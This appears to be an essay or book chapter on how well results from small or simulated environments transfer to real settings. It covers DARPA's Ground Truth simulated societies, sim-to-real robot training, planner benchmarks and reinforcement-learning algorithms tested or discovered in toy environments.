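Field results can be wrong, and researchers who study a real society rarely know the true causes of what happens in it. If two teams disagree about why a city's poor neighbourhoods have more illness, nobody can look up the answer. C4ISRNET's *DARPA seeks more accurate social science* describes Ground Truth, a programme DARPA announced in 2017, in which researchers would study simulated societies whose builders knew the causes at work.

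*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which four teams each built a simulated society and drew a causal diagram of its variables. The societies were a city, a system of financial governance, a population facing a hurricane and a state in conflict. Two research teams, led by the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University, then studied all four without seeing the diagrams. They could request surveys or experiments, but every message went through a separate evaluation team, which removed anything that might reveal the answers.

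In each of three rounds, the researchers had to explain a simulated society by drawing its causal diagram, predict what would happen in it, and prescribe actions to achieve a stated goal. The evaluators compared the diagrams with the true ones, and the builders ran the simulations forward to check the predictions and try out the prescriptions.

Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, report these scores for the two teams:

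| What the evaluators measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the team's diagram that really existed | 50% | 100% |
| Real variables that the team found | 6% | 62% |
| Causal links in the team's diagram that really existed | 0% | 43% |
| Real causal links that the team found | 0% | 27% |
| Predictions within an acceptable range | 4% | 75% |
| Prescriptions within an acceptable range | 25% | 100% |

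The last two rows leave out the society in conflict, because of a problem with its simulation.

The researchers were much better at finding variables than at working out how they were connected. Even for the team that found 27% of the links in one society, only 14% of the links it proposed existed. If that society had 100 links, the team would have proposed about 190, and 27 of them would have been real.

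Missing variables account for part of this, because a team can't find a link unless it has discovered both of the variables it connects. In the last round, the Johns Hopkins team found 58% of the variables in the financial society. If the links were spread evenly, about a third of them would connect two variables the team had found, but it found 15% of all links.

A team could give good advice without a good diagram. In the second round, both teams scored 100% on prescriptions for the city, although they had found only 11% and 12% of its causal links. The Johns Hopkins team got only 4% of its predictions for the city right. The questions differed from task to task, so the prescriptions may have been easier. But the researchers reported that their methods of prediction and prescription made little use of their diagrams.

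Naugle and colleagues expected teams to do worse in more complicated societies, and better when they had more data or understood the causes better. The results did not strongly support any of these hypotheses. Some scores even rose with complexity, probably because the researchers had more data and more experience by the later rounds. The programme had only two full research teams and four societies, and was not designed as a controlled experiment, so it could not separate these influences.

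A third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, came closer to isolating the effect of data. It applied its methods first to the data the other teams had collected in the first round, and then to everything the simulations had produced. In the hurricane society, it found 74% of the variables with the full data, compared with 41% and 31% with the other teams' data. In the financial society, it did worse on every measure with the full data.

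Success or failure in Ground Truth may not carry over to real social science, and Naugle and colleagues say the programme did not try to find out whether it does. They propose comparing each simulated society with a related real one and trying the same research methods on both. They also recommend starting with a society that has only a few variables and making it more complicated in a structured way, while keeping the research methods the same.

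The simulations may have been unfair to the researchers. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022), the Chicago team's account, reports that the names of variables often misled the team. They assumed that a familiar name meant a familiar process, but the simulated process was sometimes different. They had also learned to ignore features of human life as basic as feeling hungry, which could matter in a simulation. In a real society, researchers can rely on a lifetime of knowledge about what people do. Chapman's complaint that toy domains are too hard because they are too simple may therefore also apply to toy societies.

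But the real world is also more complicated than any of the four societies, and researchers there rarely have as much data or freedom to experiment. It is hard to say which difference matters more. The low scores do refute the idea that, given enough data, methods like these will reliably recover the causes at work in every plausible society.

### Selected cases and limited access

Comparisons between environments rarely use a random sample. Mitchell could include a topic only if psychologists had studied it often enough in both the laboratory and the field for someone to write a meta-analysis. If researchers abandon an effect after one disappointing field study, it may never appear in the data, and laboratory results will seem to transfer better than they do. Engineers tend to try only their most promising methods in the target environment, and some of those may have scored well in simulation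 by exploiting the simulator's flaws.

The choice of cases also affects the correlation, even when the small world is equally accurate throughout. Suppose a method's target score is always its small-world score minus 20 points, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation then depends on how widely the methods' small-world scores vary:

| Standard deviation of small-world scores | Correlation with target scores |
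|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.97 |
| 5 points | 0.71 |
| 2 points | 0.37 |

A team that compares only its five best methods may conclude that its simulator is useless, while a team that compares a mixture of good and bad methods may conclude that the same simulator is excellent. In the parcel example, adding two methods that come sixth and seventh in both environments raises the rank correlation from 0.8 to 0.93, although the small world is no better at ordering the original five. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the typical error in points and the range of methods they tried.

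Every direct test of transfer also needs some access to the target environment, and researchers build small worlds largely to avoid working in the target. This is the extrapolator's circle again, but a little access can still be useful. Suppose a simulation predicts that a robot will complete half its deliveries in a hospital, and the hospital allows twenty trial runs. If the prediction is right, the robot will almost always succeed between 6 and 14 times. Two successes would show that something is badly wrong, but eight would not show whether the true success rate is 50% or 40%.

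Schneider and colleagues think simulation is most valuable for work such as cleaning up nuclear sites or exploring planets, where real trials are dangerous or expensive. Researchers are also least likely to get twenty real runs to test transfer in these settings.

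## Robots trained in simulation

Robots allow a direct test of transfer because the same controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movements, can run in a simulator and then on a physical machine. The drop in performance between the two is called the *sim-to-real gap*. Roboticists also use the term *reality gap*, which Schneider and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Nick Jakobi and two co-authors.

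Engineers train robots in simulation despite the gap between simulation and reality because training on hardware is slow and damages equipment. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours of physical trials to learn to move around without hitting anything. Harder tasks might need thousands of times as many trials.

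### How a search finds the simulator's mistakes

A slightly inaccurate simulator can be good enough for testing a hand-written controller but not one found by search. Suppose the simulator underestimates how far a robot's feet slide. Most ways of walking would work about as well on a real floor as in simulation, but a few would depend on the extra grip. If those few score best in simulation, a search through thousands of controllers will choose one of them. Rodney Brooks warned of a similar problem.

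Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the *simulation optimisation bias*. They assume that nobody knows the robot's exact physical properties, such as its mass and friction, so an engineer draws several sets of plausible values and trains on all of them. The bias is the left side of this inequality:

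`E[max_θ Ĵn(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0`

Here *θ* is a controller, *ξ* is one set of physical values, and `J(θ, ξ)` is the controller's expected score with those values. `Ĵn(θ)` is its average score over the *n* sets the engineer drew. The first term is the highest `Ĵn(θ)` in the simulator, averaged over all the draws she might have made. The second is the highest average score that any single controller could achieve over the whole range of plausible values.

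For any set of simulator settings the engineer draws, the winning controller scores at least as well on that set as the controller that is best over the whole range. The best controller's simulated score equals, on average, its true score over the whole range, which is the highest achievable. The winner's simulated score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the best achievable score.

For an example with invented scores, suppose a floor is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the robot can walk in two ways:

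| | Dry floor | Wet floor | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walk | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Careful walk | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Neither walk averages more than 6. If the engineer simulates one floor, chosen at random, the winning score will be 10 when the floor is dry and 8 when it is wet, for an average of 9 and a bias of 3. On average, the winning score will exceed the chosen walk's true average by slightly more, 3.5, because half the time the search picks the fast walk, which averages only 5. If she draws two floors independently, the expected winning score falls to 7.5 and the bias to 1.5.

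Drawing more versions of the simulation reduces the bias only for the range of conditions they are drawn from. If the real floor is covered in ice and that range did not include ice, the inequality does not apply.

Muratore and colleagues use a related quantity to decide when to stop training. Their program trains a controller on one set of simulated versions, then trains copies of it further on other sets. If the copies do much better than the original on those sets, the original had adapted too closely to its own set, and the program trains again with more versions.

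They tried this on two machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that moves to balance a pole. Controllers trained on a single version of the simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only 2 trials with the ball and none with the pole. Controllers trained on many versions mostly worked on the real machines, including those from an existing method that lacked the stopping rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence for varying the simulator than for the stopping rule.

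### Jakobi's minimal simulations

In the 1990s, the usual way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality was to make simulators more accurate. Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff argued in 1996 that this would not work for complicated robots, because an accurate enough simulator would take so long to build or run that training on the real robot would be quicker. Jakobi agreed that accurate simulators were slow to build or run, but he thought most of their accuracy was unnecessary.

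He argued that a simulation has to be accurate only about the features that the controller relies on. He called the features that a designer chooses to model the *base set*, which might include how a distance sensor responds to a nearby wall. Every simulation also has *implementation aspects*, his term for details with no basis in reality that the programmer had to fill in. If the programmer knows only that a sensor returns something between 0 and 13, the program still has to return a particular number. If it always returns 7, a controller may come to rely on that value.

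Jakobi stated two conditions that are together sufficient for transfer. A controller must be *base set exclusive*, meaning that its behaviour depends only on the base set. It must also be *base set robust*, meaning that it tolerates errors in how the simulation models the base set. The first condition is more informative, because the second comes close to restating what transfer requires. Jakobi conceded that he could say little more about the second, because controllers can cope with errors in so many ways.

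Nobody can easily inspect a neural network to see whether it meets these conditions, so Jakobi designed simulations in which a controller that didn't meet them would score badly:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and model it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on it will often fail.
3. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial, by enough to cover the simulation's likely errors.

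The variation has to come between trials. Jakobi thought that controllers from the noisiest simulator in the 1995 experiment failed because the extra noise was present in every trial, so they had evolved to rely on it.

His *radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis* was that controllers that succeed reliably in a simulation built this way will transfer, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. He tested it with two robots, using an evolutionary algorithm to produce the controllers.

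The first was a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. It had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light shone from, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. The robot's distance sensors reached only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in the maze they would give the same readings as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi therefore simulated corridors without a T-junction. When the robot had gone far enough down the first corridor, the program turned it through 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second one.

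This left one serious error. A real junction has an opening behind the robot, but the simulation had a solid wall there. Jakobi treated the readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, making them high in some trials, low in some and random in others, so a successful controller had to ignore them. He also varied the width and length of the corridor, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section.

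A run of about 1,000 generations took four hours in simulation, compared with more than 17 months for the same trials on a physical robot. Jakobi then tested one of the resulting controllers 60 times in real mazes of three widths, and it took the correct turn every time. The narrowest maze was 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 centimetres.

The second robot carried a camera and had to approach a white triangle while avoiding a white square, in a black arena under lamps that flashed at different rates. Jakobi modelled the robot's movement and two ranges of brightness, but not the lamps. On the camera's scale of 0 to 15, a point on a black wall nearly always read between 0 and 13, and a point on a white shape read 14 or 15. In the simulation, readings within each range might flicker, change as the robot turned or stay fixed, depending on the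 trial, and points on the floor or ceiling could have any brightness. Because the real camera's mirror was warped, he also shifted the apparent position of everything slightly from trial to trial.

The controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the robot's rails and blocking the light. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for a similar task on the physical robot. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

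The comparison with the earlier controllers is imperfect because Jakobi used a different kind of neural network. He first tried the kind they had used, but it never learned to cope with his varied simulation. The new network may therefore account for some of his success. His difficulty also shows a limit of the method. If the simulation varies too much, no controller succeeds in it, so there is none to transfer to a real robot.

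A designer must also know which features are sufficient and which details she has invented. Jakobi admitted that these invented details, which he called implementation aspects, can be "subtle and hard to spot". She won't vary a detail she hasn't noticed, just as someone drawing one of Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams won't mark a difference they haven't thought of.

### Domain randomisation

Twenty years later, researchers working with deep neural networks adopted much the same idea under the name *domain randomisation*. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) and a later review, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), both trace it to Jakobi. The review adds that the newer methods differ mainly in changing the simulator's parameters directly.

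Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used domain randomization to teach a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. Each training image had random lighting, a slightly different camera position, up to ten distracting objects, and random colours or patterns on every surface. None of the images looked like a real table. Because an object's colour changed from image to image, the network could recognise it only by its size and shape.

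The network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 photographs of real tables, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. The larger error was still small enough for a robot to pick up objects from a cluttered table.

Randomising pictures is easier than randomising touch. Jakobi had argued that the difficulty of building a minimal simulation depends on the complexity of the base set, however complicated the robot is. Turning an object in a robot hand's fingers is hard by this standard, because the task consists almost entirely of complicated contact. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI used a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested position after another. The median number of successes in a row was 50 in simulation, the most a trial allowed, and 13 on the physical hand.

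The engineers had chosen the ranges of variation by hand, going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this step. Training starts in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time the program sets one property, such as gravity, to the edge of its current range and tests the controller. The program widens the range if the controller does well enough and narrows it if the controller does badly. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real hand would only experience 9.8.

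The final controllers had accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the hand had to carry them out. A thoroughly scrambled cube needed 43 successful actions in a row, and each controller had ten attempts:

| Ranges of variation | How the controller sensed the faces | Average successful actions | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
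|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The engineering was remarkable, but it is generous to say that the robot can solve a Rubik's cube. The hand succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Both successes depended on a cube with electronics inside. The hand would probably do better on a typical cube, because most scrambled cubes need fewer turns than the one in the test.

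The months of extra training also make it hard to tell how much the wider ranges contributed. The simpler block task offers a fairer comparison, because two controllers trained on it for the same time with the same settings, apart from the ranges. On the robot, the controller with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes, compared with 2.7 for the one with hand-chosen ranges.

Other researchers use the real robot to help choose the ranges within which the simulator varies properties such as friction and mass. The method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) trains a controller with one set of ranges, scores it on the real robot and uses the score to pick the next set. Training therefore requires the robot, but the resulting ranges suit it. The method needs only a score from each real trial, not measurements of friction or mass.

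*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the best controller for a randomised simulator loses little compared with the best controller for the real environment. One sufficient condition is that the simulator has finitely many possible versions, in which case the controller's total loss grows more slowly than the length of the task. If the loss were ten times the square root of the number of steps, for example, it would be 100 points over 100 steps and 1,000 over 10,000, so the loss per step would fall from 1 point to 0.1. This result is more reassuring for long tasks, where a controller has time to find out which version of the world it is in, than for a robot that can drop the cube in the first second. The proof also concerns the best possible controller for the randomised simulator, which training may not find.

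### Making an attribute irrelevant

Akkaya and colleagues trained one version of their vision network without any randomisation. It had to estimate the position and orientation of the cube:

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 6.5° | 7.8° | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |
| Not randomised | 4.0° | 128.8° | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |

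The network trained without randomisation estimated orientation better in simulation but was useless on real images. It had presumably learned to use details of the simulated pictures that real cameras don't reproduce.

These results bear on the dispute about isolation. Tobin's team trained a network so that lighting and colour had little effect on how well it located objects, which is different from finding that they make no difference to networks in general. In the earlier notation, the training made the score `S(a, b)` depend very little on *b*, the level of everything outside the studied attribute, so errors in the simulator's *b* matter much less.

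So separability can be a property of the solution, and an engineer can sometimes train for it. This helps a roboticist more than it helps Hanks's experimenter. The roboticist can use a controller that ignores lighting even if lighting strongly affects other controllers, but the experimenter can't base a claim about agents in general, such as Pollack's about commitment, on one agent that has learned to ignore everything else.

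Some of the omitted details still mattered. Akkaya and colleagues found signs that OpenAI's controller used its memory to infer the properties of the cube it was holding. In simulation, its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again. They also trained a second network to predict the cube's properties from the contents of the memory. This network correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance on its weight. The controller apparently stored information about the properties that affected its performance.

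Accuracy still mattered for the features the controller had to use. Akkaya's team found that their simulated fingers bent differently from the real ones. In the real hand, as in a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends before the joint nearer the tip. Correcting this improved performance significantly. They also had to round the edges of the simulated cube's pieces, because perfectly sharp ones jammed. This fits Jakobi's division well, since a simulation for training a hand can get colour very wrong if it varies the colour enough, but has to get the fingers approximately right.

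### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Engineers would like to find the best of several controllers without wearing out the robot. Akkaya and colleagues tested seven controllers for the block task, each in 500 simulated trials and 10 physical trials. Each score is the average number of successes in a row, capped at 50.

| Controller | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, widest ranges | 46.7 | 32.0 |
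| Automatic, second-widest ranges | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Hand-chosen ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's 2018 controller | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Automatic, under a day | 21.0 | 1.4 |

The linear correlation between the two columns is 0.69 and the rank correlation is 0.75. The best performer in simulation was also the best on the robot. However, the simulation results did not predict the level of performance on the robot, where the average was 10.4, compared with 37.7 in simulation.

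Most of the disagreement about order comes from the controller with hand-chosen ranges. Without it, the rank correlation rises to 0.94. The reason is probably that this controller had trained on almost the same ranges as the simulated test used, while the controllers with automatic ranges had not. An engineer can avoid this problem by testing in simulated conditions that none of the controllers has trained in.

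The simulated test was also too easy to separate the best controllers. The top two differ by less than 2 points in simulation but by 16 on the robot. Scores near the maximum cannot differ much, and a harder test might have shown which controller could handle more difficult conditions.

The figures cover only seven controllers, and three of those are the same controller at different stages of training. They also come from one robot hand and one task in 2019, so they can't show how well today's simulators predict the performance of today's robots.

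Researchers now also use simulation only to test controllers that learned from recordings of real robots. SIMPLER, a collection of simulated scenes released in 2024, copies set-ups in which people had already tested real robot arms. Another approach replaces the physics simulator with a video model, a neural network that generates the camera images expected after each movement. A controller that never trained in the simulator cannot have adapted to the simulator's errors, which removes one cause of misleadingly high scores.

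The bias can return if developers use the simulated scores to choose among many controllers. Testing fifty and keeping the best is itself a small search, so the winner may have scored highest partly because of the simulator's mistakes. Video models could make a new kind of mistake. If nearly all the grasps in a model's training videos succeeded, the model might show a cup rising with the gripper when a real cup would have slipped.

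Agreement between a simulator and a robot can also worsen over time. In 2018, OpenAI's controller for the block averaged 18.8 successes on the physical hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same controller again for their 2019 study, it averaged 4.0. They had modified the hand since then and thought this was probably why. An engineer who had measured how well simulated scores matched the original hand would have had to measure again after the changes.

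## Algorithms designed and ranked in small environments

A controller may stop working after engineers modify the robot, but they can run the training algorithm again. Then only the algorithm, or its rank among other algorithms, has to transfer, which should be easier than transferring a controller unchanged. Researchers have tested whether algorithms and their rankings transfer from small environments, both for planners and for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

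### Thirteen planners

People who write a new planner usually compare it with older ones on a shared set of problems and report which solved more. Adele Howe, who with Paul Cohen had told the 1990 workshop that benchmarks are not enough, later tested the assumptions behind such comparisons. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) ran 13 planners, some of them versions of the same program, on more than 1,400 problems from about 60 domains. A domain is a kind of task, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and a problem is a starting point and goal within it. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

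To find out how far the ranking depended on the choice of problems, they picked five domains at random, ranked the planners by how many problems they solved, and did this ten times. They then repeated the exercise with larger samples. Thirteen planners make 78 pairs, and for each pair they counted how often one planner ranked above the other:

| Domains in each sample | Pairs where one planner ranked higher all ten times | Pairs where neither ranked higher more than seven times |
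|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 20 | 51% | 24% |
| 30 | 56% | 22% |

If two planners were equally good and never tied, one of them would come out ahead all ten times only about once in 500 attempts, so the consistent pairs reflect real differences. Some of the inconsistent pairs are probably versions of the same program, which would be expected to perform similarly. The rankings in the bottom row agree partly because two random halves of the collection share about half their domains. A ranking from one half would probably be less accurate at predicting the ranking on the domains left out of it.

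Researchers don't choose domains at random. At the main planning conference in 2000, 11 of the 12 papers on improving classical planners used logistics problems. A planner that suited logistics could therefore seem better in general than it was.

Howe and Dahlman also asked developers which domains they had used while building their planners. Eight of the nine planners compared did significantly better on those domains than on the rest. One solved 83% of the problems from its own development domains and 29% of the others, not counting those on which it ran out of time. Repeatedly adjusting a planner until it solves the test problems is a slow search, and it can fit the planner to those problems much as an automatic search fits a controller to its simulator. But developers may also have picked easier domains to begin with, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

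The most troubling result came from reordering the problem files, which should have made no difference. Howe and Dahlman rewrote about 400 problems ten times each, shuffling the order in which the file listed the actions and the conditions for performing them. Although the versions were logically identical, the most sensitive planner solved some but not others for 41% of the problems, and even the least sensitive did so for 3%. The simplifying assumptions Hanks listed for Tileworld were all more substantial than the order of lines in a file.

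The time limit and the choice of computer mattered less. The planners usually succeeded within seconds or not at all, and any time limit above 15 minutes would have given much the same results. Running them on a computer with less than half the speed and half the memory did not significantly change how many problems any of them solved, though both computers were weaker than those some developers had in mind. Howe and Dahlman did not test the effect of the planners' settings but relied on earlier studies. In one of these, Pollack and two colleagues found a good default strategy for one type of planner, though other strategies still worked better in some circumstances.

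These results concern transfer from one set of standard problems to another. In scheduling, a related field, Howe and other colleagues found in 1999 that performance on the standard problems did not carry over to problems with a realistic structure. The blocks world is a poor guide for a different reason. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) point out that a program can solve any blocks problem without searching, by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. (Finding the shortest plan is much harder.) They warn against drawing conclusions about planning in general from domains with such a shortcut.

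Planning competitions partly remedy this by running every entry on new domains that the developers haven't seen, so the rankings reflect performance beyond the domains used in development. In 2000 the judges gave awards to two groups of planners because "it was impossible to say that any one planner was the best".

### One tiny environment for each ability

If no method is best everywhere, it may be more useful to find out what each one can do. Osband, Doron and colleagues built a collection of very small environments for this purpose in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each environment targets a particular difficulty, such as exploration or memory, and leaves out as much else as possible. They compare the environments to the unit tests programmers use to check one part of a program at a time.

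In one environment, the agent sees a signal meaning left or right, walks down a corridor for a set number of steps, and earns a reward if it then turns in the direction signaled. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well in corridors of up to 30 steps but no better than chance in longer ones, because its developers had trained it on stretches of experience 30 steps long. Finding the cause of the same failure in a large video game could have taken weeks.

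Another environment, deep sea, tests exploration. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Every move to the right carries a small penalty, but moving right every time brings a large reward at the bottom. An agent that just avoids the small penalties learns to go left. One that chooses at random finds the large reward with probability `2^(−N)` per attempt on a grid with *N* rows. In the 10,000 attempts allowed, it should find the reward about ten times on a grid of 10 rows, but it has only about a 1% chance of finding it at all on a grid of 20.

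Osband and colleagues tested three algorithms on grids of 10 to 50 rows. Only one, designed for efficient exploration, coped with the larger grids. Testing a range of sizes shows how quickly performance gets worse as the problem grows. This is better evidence about even larger problems than a score at one size, though predicting performance on them still requires extrapolation.

The suite is useful mainly for explaining failures. An agent that can't remember one signal for 31 steps will fail at any task that requires doing so. Passing is less informative, since an agent might remember well and explore well in separate environments but fail when a task needs both. The designers deliberately kept such combinations out of the suite. They offer it as a diagnostic tool and don't report how well its scores predict performance in larger environments.

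### Repeating the Rainbow study on a small budget

*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) came closer to checking such a prediction. Rainbow, which Leike and colleagues later tried on their safety gridworlds, adds six improvements to DQN, an earlier algorithm that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Rainbow's inventors had tested each improvement on 57 Atari games, by adding it to DQN and by removing it from Rainbow. Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether the inventors would have reached the same conclusions in small environments.

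One practical reason they asked was the computing time that Atari experiments need. Training one agent on one game took about five days on a specialised processor, so five runs on all 57 games took 34,200 hours. They used four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where training took under two hours on an ordinary processor. They also used MinAtar, a set of five Atari games reduced to a 10-by-10 grid.

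The main conclusion from Atari held, since combining all the improvements again gave the best agent overall. But the results differed for one improvement, *distributional* learning, in which the agent estimates the whole range of possible future rewards instead of only the average. It had helped on Atari, but in the small environments, adding it to DQN sometimes made the agent worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes made the agent better. Obando-Ceron and Castro used the published Atari results instead of rerunning those experiments, so differences in the programs or their settings may explain part of the disagreement.

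Rankings also differed between the small environments. A version of Rainbow with a different way of representing the range of rewards did worse than the original on the classic control tasks but mostly beat it on MinAtar. Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest that the newer version works better with networks designed for images, which were used for MinAtar but not for the control tasks, where the input is only a few numbers. If so, the ranking depends more on the kind of input than on the size of the environment.

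Small environments can also make a good method look unpromising. M-IQN, an algorithm that had set a new record on Atari, was hardly better than its predecessor in either set of small environments, so someone who tested it only there might have abandoned it.

One finding did carry over from the small environments to the large ones. DQN originally combined an error measure called the Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large errors, with RMSProp, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network to reduce its errors). Obando-Ceron and Castro found that plain squared error worked much better in every small environment they tried. On 60 Atari games, squared error with a newer optimiser, Adam, easily beat the original combination. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better. The Huber loss was therefore a sensible choice for the original optimiser, but later researchers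 who changed the optimiser were worse off for keeping it.

Such an interaction can mislead experimenters who vary only the algorithm and hold everything else fixed. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) tests every new learning rule with the same network and the same Adam settings. This is good practice because any difference in performance then comes from the rule, but if rules interact with optimisers as the two losses did, the winning rule may be the best only when used with Adam.

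Small environments also let researchers do enough runs to get precise results. Obando-Ceron and Castro's results on the control tasks were too uncertain to interpret with ten runs per agent, so they did a hundred. Few people have the compute to do that on Atari. A researcher with limited compute may therefore have to choose between a precise answer about a small environment and an imprecise one about a larger environment. The experiment on error measures suggests that researchers could look for promising findings in small environments and use the larger ones to check them.

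### Learning rules that a computer finds

People designed all the algorithms in the Rainbow study, but a computer can also search for algorithms in small environments. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that used simple control tasks and grid worlds. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects each prediction using the next one. When it started from DQN instead, it found two improved algorithms that also performed well on Atari games.

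Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a complete learning rule in 15 toy environments, which were grid worlds and simple chains of decisions with a delayed reward. The rule is itself a neural network, and the search has four steps:

1. Start many agents, each in one of the toy environments.
2. Let every agent learn with the same rule. The rule takes in the agent's rewards, its predictions and how likely it was to choose each action it took. It returns a change to the agent's behaviour and a new target for its predictions.
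3. After every few updates, adjust the rule in the direction that would have earned the agents more reward.
4. When an agent's training ends, replace it with a new one in another environment, and continue until the rule stops improving.

The rule never receives the agent's observations or a list of possible actions, so it can't learn to depend on the layout of a particular grid, and it can run unchanged in an environment with completely different observations and actions. The researchers gave the agent's predictions no fixed meaning, but under the discovered rule the predictions came to encode estimates of future reward, as they do in most algorithms designed by people.

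Oh and colleagues used the rule to train agents from scratch on Atari games, and the agents exceeded human scores on 14 of them. This is a striking result for a rule learned in toy environments, most of which were simple enough for an agent to store its behaviour in a table. People still had to choose settings such as the learning rate for the new games.

The discovered rule transferred to Atari better than its ranking against other algorithms did. It beat A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, in most of the toy environments, but A2C was better overall on Atari, although the discovered rule did better on a few games. The search had picked the rule for its performance in the toy environments, so its lead there was a poor guide to its rank elsewhere.

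### One faithful world or many varied ones

The discovered rule did better on Atari when the search used more toy environments. The kind of environment also mattered, and chains with delayed rewards were particularly helpful. Oh and colleagues suggest that a small but carefully chosen set might contain most of the important difficulties. Variety probably helps here much as domain randomisation helps robots, by penalising anything that depends on the details of one environment.

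The lead researcher and a partly new team later ran a larger search. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of their 2025 paper in *Nature*, reports that a rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any rule designed by people. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player.

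The search found Disco57 on Atari, so this score shows how well the rule suits the environments that produced it. Disco57 also worked well on three benchmarks that the search had not used (the games Crafter and NetHack, and a set of games called ProcGen), which is better evidence for transfer. Another rule, Disco103, came from a more varied collection of environments and was stronger still. On their project page, *disco rl*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) suggest that automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in future.

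It is hard to say how much of this progress came from variety, because the 2025 search had far more computing power and a different design from the 2020 one, as well as more complicated environments. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between ways of discovering learning rules. The new environments were all games, so success in them doesn't show that the rules would work well for a hospital robot.

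Variety can't fully replace a close resemblance to the target. Suppose a method's score in any environment is the sum of its general ability and a knack for that environment. Suppose also that the two parts vary equally among methods, and that a knack for one environment usually says nothing about a knack for another. The exception is a faithful small world, where the knack has a correlation of 0.8 with the knack for the target. The scores from each kind of test would then have these correlations with scores elsewhere:

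| Where someone tests the methods | Correlation with scores in the target | Correlation with scores in an unrelated environment |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated small world | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fifteen varied small worlds | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited varied small worlds | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One faithful small world | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Averaging an algorithm's scores over many environments cancels out how well it suits particular ones and leaves its general ability, which is only half of what determines its score in the target environment. The other half is how well it suits the target. A small environment that closely models the target captures some of this, but it predicts performance in an unrelated environment no better than any other single environment does. A hospital choosing software for its own corridors should therefore prefer tests in a good model of those corridors, while someone designing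 an algorithm for strangers to use should prefer tests in a variety of environments.

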